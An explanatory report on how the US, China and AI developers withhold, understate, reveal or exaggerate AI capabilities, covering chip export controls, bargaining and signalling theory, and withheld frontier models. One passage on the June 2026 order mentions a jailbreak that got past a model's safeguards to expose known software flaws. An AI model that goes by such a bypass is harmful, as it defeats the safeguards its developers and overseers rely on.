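# How states hide, understate and advertise their AI capabilities

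## What does it mean for a state to hide or advertise an AI capability?

Governments and companies that build artificial intelligence choose how much of their work to show rivals. They can withhold a finished system from the public, understate its abilities, display them openly, or exaggerate them. States have long made the same choices about weapons, concealing some and displaying others. The main parties in AI are the United States and China, and these choices matter because each government bases its policy partly on an estimate of how far the other has got. A government that gets this estimate wrong may race against a threat that does not exist or miss a real one.

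### What there is to hide or show

The most visible kind of AI capability is a model, the trained program that answers questions, writes code or operates other software. A frontier model performs at or near the best level reached so far. Its developer can sell access to it over the internet, which lets outsiders test what it does but not examine its internals. The developer can also publish the numerical parameters produced by training, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and examine. Alternatively, the developer can keep the model in-house and tell nobody about it.

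The methods that produce a model are the design of the network, the choice of training data, and the techniques that get more out of the same hardware. These can be kept in a document or an engineer's memory, where satellites can't photograph them.

Compute, the processing power available for training and running models, comes from chips in data centres. A large data centre is hard to conceal, but it is easier to hide which chips are inside and who uses them. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a third country, a practice known as remote access, so even a perfect count of the chips in China would not measure all of China's compute.

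It is also hard for outsiders to tell what a government uses AI for. The same model can serve a bank or an air force, and inspecting its parameters or the building it runs in won't show which. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, complains in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between military and civilian organisations. The American armed forces also buy AI from commercial companies, so Chinese analysts face much the same difficulty.

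### Withholding, understating, revealing, exaggerating

Withholding means keeping a capability, or information about it, from outsiders. American research on stealth aircraft was public at first. The government then classified it and kept the F-117 and the B-2 secret until it chose to reveal them late in the Cold War. The strategist Thomas Mahnken uses this example in *Selective Disclosure*, an essay on when to show weapons and when to hide them (Mahnken, 2021). The closest parallel in AI is the withheld model, a working model that its developer or government keeps from general use. American companies have several.

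Understating a capability means leading others to think it is smaller than it is. Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of memory chips, reportedly recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell below the limits in American export rules. This example is only suggestive, because the Congressional Research Service takes it from a single industry analysis and the lower figures might also reflect a real change in the chips.

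Revealing means showing a real capability. Huawei did this in August 2023 when it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than many in Washington had thought China could produce.

Exaggerating means claiming more capability than one has. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to hold a spoken conversation about live footage, but Google had given the model still images and typed prompts.

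Withholding, understating or exaggerating a capability can be a signal, which is an act or statement meant to change what another party believes about one's strength or intentions. Intelligence officers distinguish denial, which keeps true information from a rival, from deception, which supplies false information. Withholding is denial, and exaggerating is deception if the speaker knows the claim is false. Understating is denial if the developer stays silent about its best results, and deception if it publishes a false number.

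In selective disclosure, a state or company reveals that a capability exists, or shows part of it, but keeps the details secret. Mahnken distinguishes this from ordinary classification by its purpose, which is to provoke a response from a rival, such as heavy spending on defences, rather than to delay one. He also suggests hinting at a capability that may not exist, at which point selective disclosure becomes deception. His examples are all military. The mechanism probably carries over to AI, but with a complication that does not arise with missiles.

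### Why AI is awkward to read

When China paraded the DF-21D anti-ship missile through Beijing in 2015, the message clearly came from the state. With AI, the sender is less often clear. Of the examples above, only the stealth aircraft are plainly an act of state. In a study of costly signals (signals that are believable because a weaker or less sincere sender would lose too much by sending them), researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, point out that private companies lead much of the innovation and that their motives can diverge from their country's. A company's commercial decision can therefore look like a message from its government, and a government can also make use of a company decision it never ordered.

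For example, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, said on a November 17, 2026, earnings call that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Colette Kress, the acting chief executive, who made the announcement, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

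Outsiders could explain Nvidia's halt to H200 sales in China in several ways. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, and Commerce Department officials had filed a new rule on Chinese use of American chips one day before. Congress was moving towards tighter limits, and Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) listed several chip-export bills. Demand may also have been weak. Technopolis News, a small trade outlet, reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Given the timing, the halt could have been a message from Washington, an attempt by Nvidia to protect itself, or a decision to give up on a market that was closing anyway.

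Chinese buyers' decisions are no easier to interpret. A Chinese company that declines an American chip may have found a better one, or the government may have told it to decline. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (December 2025) noted that Beijing had told companies not to use American technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than go on relying on better Nvidia hardware. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says industry constraints and government priorities both push Chinese developers in particular directions. An outsider who sees only the direction cannot tell which of the two caused it.

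States sometimes reveal information without meaning to. American officials take months to prepare an export rule, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the preparations can tip off Chinese companies, which may then stockpile chips before the rule arrives. This is not strictly a signal, because nobody intended it, but a rival may still read it as one.

### Three grades of evidence for intent

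Several actors can be responsible for the same act, so a claim about what a state intended needs evidence beyond the fact that the act took place. Three grades of evidence are enough to sort most cases.

*Documented instruction* is the strongest evidence. A rule, an order, a licence condition or an on-record statement by an official shows that the state told a company what to do. American chip controls are documented this way, since the government publishes them in the Federal Register. A news agency's account of an order, such as the Reuters report about Beijing, is weaker than the order itself but much stronger than a guess from circumstances.

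*State approval or use* means that a government licensed, funded, praised or exploited something a company did. For example, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China after Huang had lobbied for months. The Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler then said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Approval shows that a government found an act acceptable or useful, but not that the act was the government's idea.

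*Coincidence of timing* is the weakest grade of evidence, and people rely on it heavily. There is no better evidence that Nvidia's halt in November 2026 was a move by Washington. An American case shows how timing can mislead. In August 2022, the month of large Chinese military exercises around Taiwan, US officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China. From Beijing this could easily have looked like retaliation. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that, according to an official involved, the controls were not a direct response and work on them was already well under way, though the exercises made it more urgent. The official has an interest in saying so, but the account describes something between retaliation and accident, which the timing alone could not have shown.

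Coincidences are also common, so a single well-timed launch is poor evidence of a plan. The Congressional Research Service lists 13 Federal Register notices on chip controls between October 2022 and September 2025, bunched around eight dates. A product launched on a random day in those three years would have had a little over a one in five chance of falling within two weeks of one of those dates. Counting summits, ministerial visits and congressional hearings would raise that chance.

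The grades favour claims about governments that publish their instructions, and readers should correct for this bias. Washington publishes most of its chip rules, while Chinese regulators have attached both public and confidential conditions to the business of foreign chip companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A claim about an order from Beijing may therefore get a low grade only because the order wasn't published. Washington also gives private instructions, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022, so claims about both governments need some correction, but those about Beijing need more.

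### The chips and the controls

Most arguments about timing concern American export controls, which require a licence to sell certain chips and chipmaking tools to China. Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker versions of its chips for the Chinese market.

| Nvidia generation, oldest first | Main AI chips | Versions designed for China |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | A800 |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | H800, H20 |
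| Blackwell | B200 and the Grace Blackwell systems | B30 and B40 |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin systems | none so far |

China's main domestic alternative is Ascend, a family of AI chips from Huawei.

The general controls followed on October 7, 2022, about six weeks after Nvidia's private notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the export control system, justified them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by citing China's military modernisation and its policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Nvidia responded with chips that stayed just inside the limits, such as the A800, for which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted these chips too, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The 2023 rules worked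 partly by adding two measures, total processing performance, which is roughly raw computing speed, and performance density, which relates that speed to the size of the chip.

Policy became less steady in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a three-tier worldwide licensing scheme with China in the strictest tier. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. That spring officials also began to require a licence for the H20 chip, and by August they had approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip.

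On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the US government. The German broadcaster DW quoted him as saying that Blackwell and Rubin chips were not "part of this deal". The H200 is a generation behind, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as well suited to large-scale training. The paper cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories would make in 2026.

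The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave the permission legal form in January 2026. An H200 bound for China still needs a licence, but officials now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it, provided that the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An American laboratory must test the chips before they go to China, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. Blackwell's main chips are above the limits, so officials still presume they will refuse licences for them.

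The Chinese government also restricts imports of AI chips. The first H200s reached the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, under import licences that Chinese officials grant case by case, and each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

The United States next restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Under a rule in force since November 19, 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which works out at about 570 of the most powerful chips covered by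 the January policy. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Congress may now take part of the decision on chip sales to China away from the executive. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of December 4 the ban was not yet law, and selling a Blackwell chip to a Chinese customer still required a licence, which officials refused by default.

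## When does it pay to reveal a capability, and when to hide it?

The theory of when to show strength and when to hide it comes from the study of war. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that could foresee how it would end should both prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that each government knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them.

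### Why rivals can't simply tell each other the truth

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory. The whole prize is worth 1. If A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, then A can expect *p* − *a* from fighting and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, a range that exists because fighting causes losses. With *p* at 0.6 and losses of 0.1 each, both prefer peace if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7.

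Bargaining can still fail if A doesn't know how strong B is. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B either accepts or fights over, and that each side again loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A would win with probability 0.7 against a weak B but only 0.4 against a strong one, so a weak B will give up as much as 0.8 of the prize and a strong B no more than 0.5. Either would accept a demand for 0.5. Demanding 0.8 gets A 0.8 if B is weak, but starts a war worth only 0.3 to A if B is strong. The larger demand gets A more on average whenever A thinks the chance that B is weak is above 40%, so A can rationally risk a war that neither side wants.

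B can't solve this by announcing that it is strong. A weak B that made the same announcement, and was believed, would keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.2, so A has no reason to believe the announcement from either. Fearon proves a more general version. If talk costs nothing, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays where it was. (He allows an exception for states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation.)

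States may also hide strength because revealing it could make them vulnerable, spoil a first strike or make them look like the aggressor. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew far more about its own largely untested army, but it couldn't use this knowledge in the negotiations because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. Fearon called this account of concealment plausible but did not claim to have worked out the theory behind it.

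His second explanation for war is that states, even when they hide nothing from each other, may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain once the balance of power changes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to advanced AI and gives more weight to the second.

Fearon assumed that states have secrets about their strength. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, showed why states would create such secrets. In their models, two states start with no private information, choose how much to arm, and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

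The numbers above give a simplified version of the logic. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would demand 0.8, and B would do better to arm in secret and fight, provided that arming cost less than 0.3. If A were sure that B had armed, it would demand only 0.5, and B could have saved the money by not arming. B therefore gains by doing the opposite of what A expects. This is one reason a weak state may arm in secret, but Meirowitz and Sartori's result also covers strong states.

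However, secrecy also creates suspicion. Debs and Monteiro (2013) found in *Known Unknowns* that peace holds when rivals can see a military investment clearly, because the threat of a preventive war deters any large and sudden shift in power. When they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. A state that isn't arming can therefore be attacked too, if it can't prove that it isn't.

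### What makes a signal believable

States can easily make false claims, so a state that wants to be believed needs a costly signal, meaning an action it would be reluctant to take if it were bluffing. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad, and making public commitments that leaders would lose support at home for breaking. Some of these are believable partly because they raise the risk of war.

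*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper in international relations, credits Fearon's later work with two general types of costly signal, and CSET applies four types to AI. The four differ in when the sender incurs the cost. A government or company *ties its hands* when it makes a public promise that is costly only if broken, such as a pledge to test its models. A *sunk cost* is incurred from the start, such as the cost of building a large testing facility. *Instalment costs* come in the future, as when a state commits to accounting for the chips in its data centres. CSET also counts Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released something similarly capable as an instalment cost. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recover them depending on what it does later. CSET's example is investment in interpretable models, whose workings people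 can inspect.

Nearly all of these examples concern intentions, and a company that sincerely promises to test its models may still have poor ones. To prove a *capability*, a developer has to show something that a weaker developer could not have produced. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro was strong evidence because anyone could buy the phone and take it apart, whereas a company with a weaker model could have made Google's edited Gemini video. But the most convincing evidence is often also the most useful to a rival who wants to respond.

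### Secrets that stop working once a rival knows them

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) examines this trade-off. A tank still works if the enemy knows about it, but some capabilities depend on a weakness that the enemy hasn't noticed and may become worthless once the enemy repairs it. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities. A state can't use one to deter an enemy while keeping it secret, but may lose it by revealing it. Merely claiming to have one isn't credible, because a state without it could make the same claim, which is Fearon's problem with cheap talk.

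On one account, whether to reveal a capability depends on how unique it is and how well the adversary can respond. Revealing it may let the adversary counter it, which a state can tolerate only if it has other ways to do the same job. To respond, the adversary might need to change a few lines of code or rebuild a fleet.

| | Adversary can fix the weakness easily | Adversary can fix it only slowly |
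|---|---|---|
| **The only capability of its kind** | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| **One of several** | Depends on the case | Reveal |

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), an earlier essay by the same pair, gives an example from each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, that could interfere with Soviet command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and Washington did not signal that it had the programme. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept these communications was useful but far from unique, and changing the procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets.

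Their main test is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War, which Long described in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet ballistic-missile submarines. American leaders valued this because it could warn them of a major war, and they had few other sources of warning. They also thought the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily, so they kept the capability secret, as the theory says they should. Then a spy ring around US Navy member John Walker revealed it to the Soviets, who built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines that carried them close to home, protected by other Soviet forces. The United States took years to recover part of the capability.

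By the 1980s Washington was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines however much they learned. Navy chiefs now talked openly about the capability, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

The evidence is better for hiding in the 1960s than for revealing in the 1980s. Walker's leak in effect tested whether the Americans were right to fear countermeasures, and the Soviets did respond. But Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that the Soviet navy might have moved closer to home anyway, because longer-range missiles let it act on an old preference for defence. Long judges the disclosures of the 1980s "fairly effective", but an American's account of their purpose cannot establish how they affected decisions in Moscow.

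A state can sometimes avoid choosing between hiding and revealing a capability by disclosing only part of it, as Holmes recommends. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked and apparently fed them false information about how they worked. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth. Holmes also describes a drawback of total secrecy that Green and Long leave out. Crews cannot practise realistically with a weapon that nobody may see, so it may perform badly when they need it.

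Mahnken uses more criteria for deciding whether to disclose a capability. Besides how quickly the adversary would respond, he considers how much effort the response would take, how the adversary's bureaucracy would react, and how much importance the adversary attaches to the capability. His last criterion is how quickly the revealing state can take the next step in the competition, which matters a great deal in AI because the next step may be a better model that the developer has already trained.

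### When the rival copies instead of countering

In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), part of an exchange with Green and Long, Allison and Herzog warned that revealing a capability can spread the technology. A rival that learns of it may build the same thing, and so may countries that were never the intended audience. This danger differs from the one in the submarine case, where the Soviets responded to American tracking by changing how they used their own submarines.

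The two variables partly cover this problem if copying counts as an adversary response. A capability that is hard to counter but easy to copy would then move towards the "conceal" side of the table. But uniqueness becomes harder to judge, because a state that reveals one of several similar capabilities may help others acquire all of them. The audience also grows, since criminal groups can learn from a message meant for Moscow or Beijing.

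Buchanan (2016) argues that states and other groups borrow cyber techniques from one another, and that security sometimes means giving up a capability so that adversaries are less likely to get it. But not every capability spreads. The Wilson Center's *How States Drive the Diffusion of Cyber Capabilities* points to operations that need a physical test bed, probably including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Developers may have tuned the code for such operations so finely to one target that it is of little use against others. The risk of copying therefore varies a lot between capabilities, and a general rule for or against disclosure would not suit all of them.

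### Revealing in a crisis

Green and Long think revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime. In a major war, a state will simply use what it has. Long argued on the podcast that in a crisis, a rival that learns of its own weaknesses can back down, fix them and reopen the dispute two years later, unless the other side has secured its political gain.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen et al., 2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more favourable to revealing capabilities in a crisis. It uses a formal model of an aggressor and a defender, and finds three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense.

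A state that is much stronger than its rival realises can reveal a capability instead of applying military pressure. This works only if the gap is real and the rival notices the display and revises its estimate. Between states of similar strength, revealing a capability can reduce risk by reminding a leader who is gambling of what a war might bring. If China quarantined Taiwan, for example, the United States might demonstrate a new technology and send fewer ships and bombers. The defender would need good intelligence about the other side's leaders to know that they were gambling. A state can also reveal a capability to compensate for a poor performance in another war. The report therefore expected Russia, whose forces had done badly in Ukraine, to show off new weapons more than the United States would.

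Long's disagreement with CSIS is partly about which period matters. The CSIS model concerns whether a display gets the two sides through the present crisis, while Long is worried about the next one. His objection is strong for a capability that a rival could neutralise in weeks and much weaker for one that would take a decade. CSIS also argues that states show new weapons to make up for a damaged reputation. If so, an observer should treat a sudden display as possible evidence of weakness and will want proof that the capability is real.

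### Four AI cases

Green and Long developed their theory for weapons, so applying it to AI takes some judgement. The table below uses their two variables and counts copying as a form of response.

| Capability | How easily could the owner replace it? | How quickly could a rival respond? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic method | Not easily, while nobody else has it | Quickly, by copying | Hide the method, perhaps show the results |
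| Large data centre | More easily, if the owner has others | Slowly, by building its own | Reveal |
| Stock of software vulnerabilities | Single flaws easily, the whole stock less so | Often quickly, by patching | Hide most of it |
| Released model | Easily, if a better one is ready | Quickly if the rival can copy it | Release once a successor exists |

**An algorithmic method.** Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train equally good models with half the compute. Unlike a clandestine weapon, the method would keep working after it was revealed, because rivals can't patch it away. But the laboratory could lose its lead by revealing it, so the prediction is still that the laboratory will hide it. Holmes's compromise of showing the effect and hiding the mechanism seems attractive here, since the laboratory can publish a model's results without explaining how it trained the model.

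Showing a capability while hiding the method behind it is harder with AI than with a stealth aircraft. Competitors learn from impressive results that a line of research is worth funding, and engineers who change jobs take what they know with them. Secrecy may not hold for long in any case. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND analysis (Sytsma, 2026), finds that the cost of reproducing a frontier AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, and attributes this to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge. Hiding a method can slow the spread of knowledge, but it doesn't stop hardware from improving.

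The theory favours disclosing a large data centre. It keeps working after a rival learns of it, and the rival needs chips, electricity and time to match it. A data centre is also expensive to build for show, so it works as a sunk-cost signal. It is evidence of investment and potential, but a poor guide to what the owner has trained inside.

The prediction also depends on who owns the data centre. If an American company announces a huge one, Beijing can do little to interfere with it. If a Chinese company announces one full of American chips, Washington may tighten export controls, possibly quickly. Under the same theory, then, the American company may benefit from advertising and the Chinese one from saying little about its hardware. A known site is also easier to sabotage, an idea central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed scheme of deterrence between AI powers.

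**A stock of software vulnerabilities** fits best, and Long uses a software flaw to explain what a clandestine capability is. If a government tells a rival which flaw it can exploit, the rival can fix it, so the advice is to conceal the stock. A government with many flaws in reserve might give up one to prove that it can find them, but the rival still would not know how many others remained.

AI can push this decision either way. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, signed by executives and technical leaders who want the US government to lift export controls on two Anthropic models, says AI makes it much easier to find flaws and write code to exploit them. If so, each flaw becomes easier to replace, and the owner loses less by revealing some. But a rival with a similar model may find the same flaws, so a hidden flaw can lose its value even if its owner never discloses it.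 Unlike with a Soviet submarine, both sides also often use the same software. A government that hides a flaw in a common operating system leaves its own hospitals and banks exposed, a risk that neither of Green and Long's variables captures.

**A released model.** A developer who releases a model has already chosen to reveal it, so the theory is more useful for deciding when to release it. Mahnken's last criterion suggests releasing a model when a stronger one is nearly ready, because whatever rivals learn from it will soon be out of date. A developer with one outstanding model and no successor should be more reluctant. The form of release also matters, because a company can withdraw access it sells over the internet but cannot recall an open-weight model.

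A release is also a poor way to signal intentions. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that foundation models, general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks, make it cheaper to turn civilian AI to military use. A developer may not know everything its model can do, and users sometimes find abilities that the developer's tests missed. Fearon, by contrast, assumes that states know their own strength and choose whether to reveal it.

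The theory fits least well on who decides whether to reveal a capability. In Green and Long's theory, a government weighs its own political gain against its military loss. An AI company that releases a model earns revenue and attracts staff and investors, while its government may bear much of the strategic loss. Ernest Herold, a former NATO official and IBM executive who appeared on the International Security podcast with Long, said that companies want sales while governments want secrecy. He thought most contractors chose secrecy to keep the government as a client, but added that technology firms come from a culture of sharing and open standards. A company with millions of private customers has less reason to put the government first, so it may release a model that the government would rather have kept secret.

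## Which frontier models are withheld, and who decides?

American companies and the US government have both kept frontier models from the public, and the government's role grew in 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic chose to limit access to its strongest model. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of two newer models. By December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, was examining models before their release and had asked companies to stop some of their research. There is much less public evidence about China.

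### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as its most capable model but did not put it on general sale. Only a consortium of technology companies could use it, under Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The stated reason was to give companies that run critical parts of the internet, and the maintainers of open-source software, time to make their code more secure, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

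Anthropic restricted the use of Mythos but advertised its existence. It published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling. In the card, Anthropic reported that Mythos broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, and was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The consortium's members could test the model themselves, but most outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for this.

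Anthropic's next steps fit a safety motive. It extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company again admitted only vetted partners when it released Mythos 5. Meanwhile, it sold the public Claude Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards. These steps also fit a commercial motive, because a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell is a good advertisement, and the consortium's members are also potential customers.

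The Fable and Mythos lines also make it harder to say whether a model is being withheld. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a weak source because it is a guide on a personal site, reports that Anthropic describes the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to another model, while Mythos answers many of them for approved users. If so, the public can already use the model, and Anthropic is withholding some of its abilities.

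On September 1, OpenAI also announced a limited release. It said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). They had to convince investors that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were safe. A limited release helps with both, so we can't tell from it which goal mattered more to them.

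### The June order

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it concluded that it could not comply any other way, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *On official instructions, Anthropic Fable 5 is taken off the grid* (2026), by the German software firm Inosoft, attributes the directive to the Commerce Department.

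The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models but objected that this order followed no transparent process. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

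This is a documented instruction, the strongest grade of evidence, but only for what the government did. The account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend. The government may also have had a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The only evidence connecting that dispute to the June order is that the dispute came first.

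An observer in Beijing would have had trouble telling whether Fable 5 could do something alarming that Anthropic had failed to contain, as American officials said, or whether the officials had misunderstood an ordinary software task, as Anthropic said. The policy was clearer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, which Washington had now applied to a model people were already using. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval, and Fable 5 reportedly returned on July 1.

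### Review before release

Ten days before that order, on June 2, President Trump had taken a gentler approach with an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to a CNN report cited in *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) recount in *New AI Executive Order* that the administration had withdrawn a previous version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing.

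Companies met officials at the White House on August 4 to go over the draft framework. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The tests are classified under the June order. There is a clear security reason for this, because a published test would show rivals which abilities worry US officials and would help developers train their models to pass. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a late model has failed the review or isn't finished.

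The Trump administration's pre-release review covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). It excludes open-weight models, which developers can't recall once they are released.

Officials may be using the voluntary review more forcefully than its name suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He didn't name them, and it isn't clear whether he was counting the two models in the June order. A company might well accept a rejection without legal force, since the government had shown in June what it could do to a company it distrusted. Without the names, outsiders can't check how often officials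 have overruled a developer, or why.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December the companies and the government jointly revealed a capability but kept its details secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to VandeHei, the private talks with the government had begun in the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute, but they had not done so.

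The first official statement came on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and called these and quantum computing together a "significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions can be true if the danger is real but years away, but they left it unclear how worried the agencies were.

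Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

The companies did disclose that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and that the new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics. This suggests that the weaknesses affect the few older public-key methods that those standards are meant to replace. The NSA also told operators in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites. But the guidance covers methods that the government hasn't approved for its own use, so they may not be the ones with the newly discovered weaknesses.

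The partial disclosure caused confusion. Rumours had circulated online for two weeks before the announcement, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. On November 30, Anthropic published unrelated research on cryptography, and when the NSA issued its warning two days later, it was unclear whether the two were connected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, complained that the people who knew the facts were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, while everyone else was working from "breadcrumbs". Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly.

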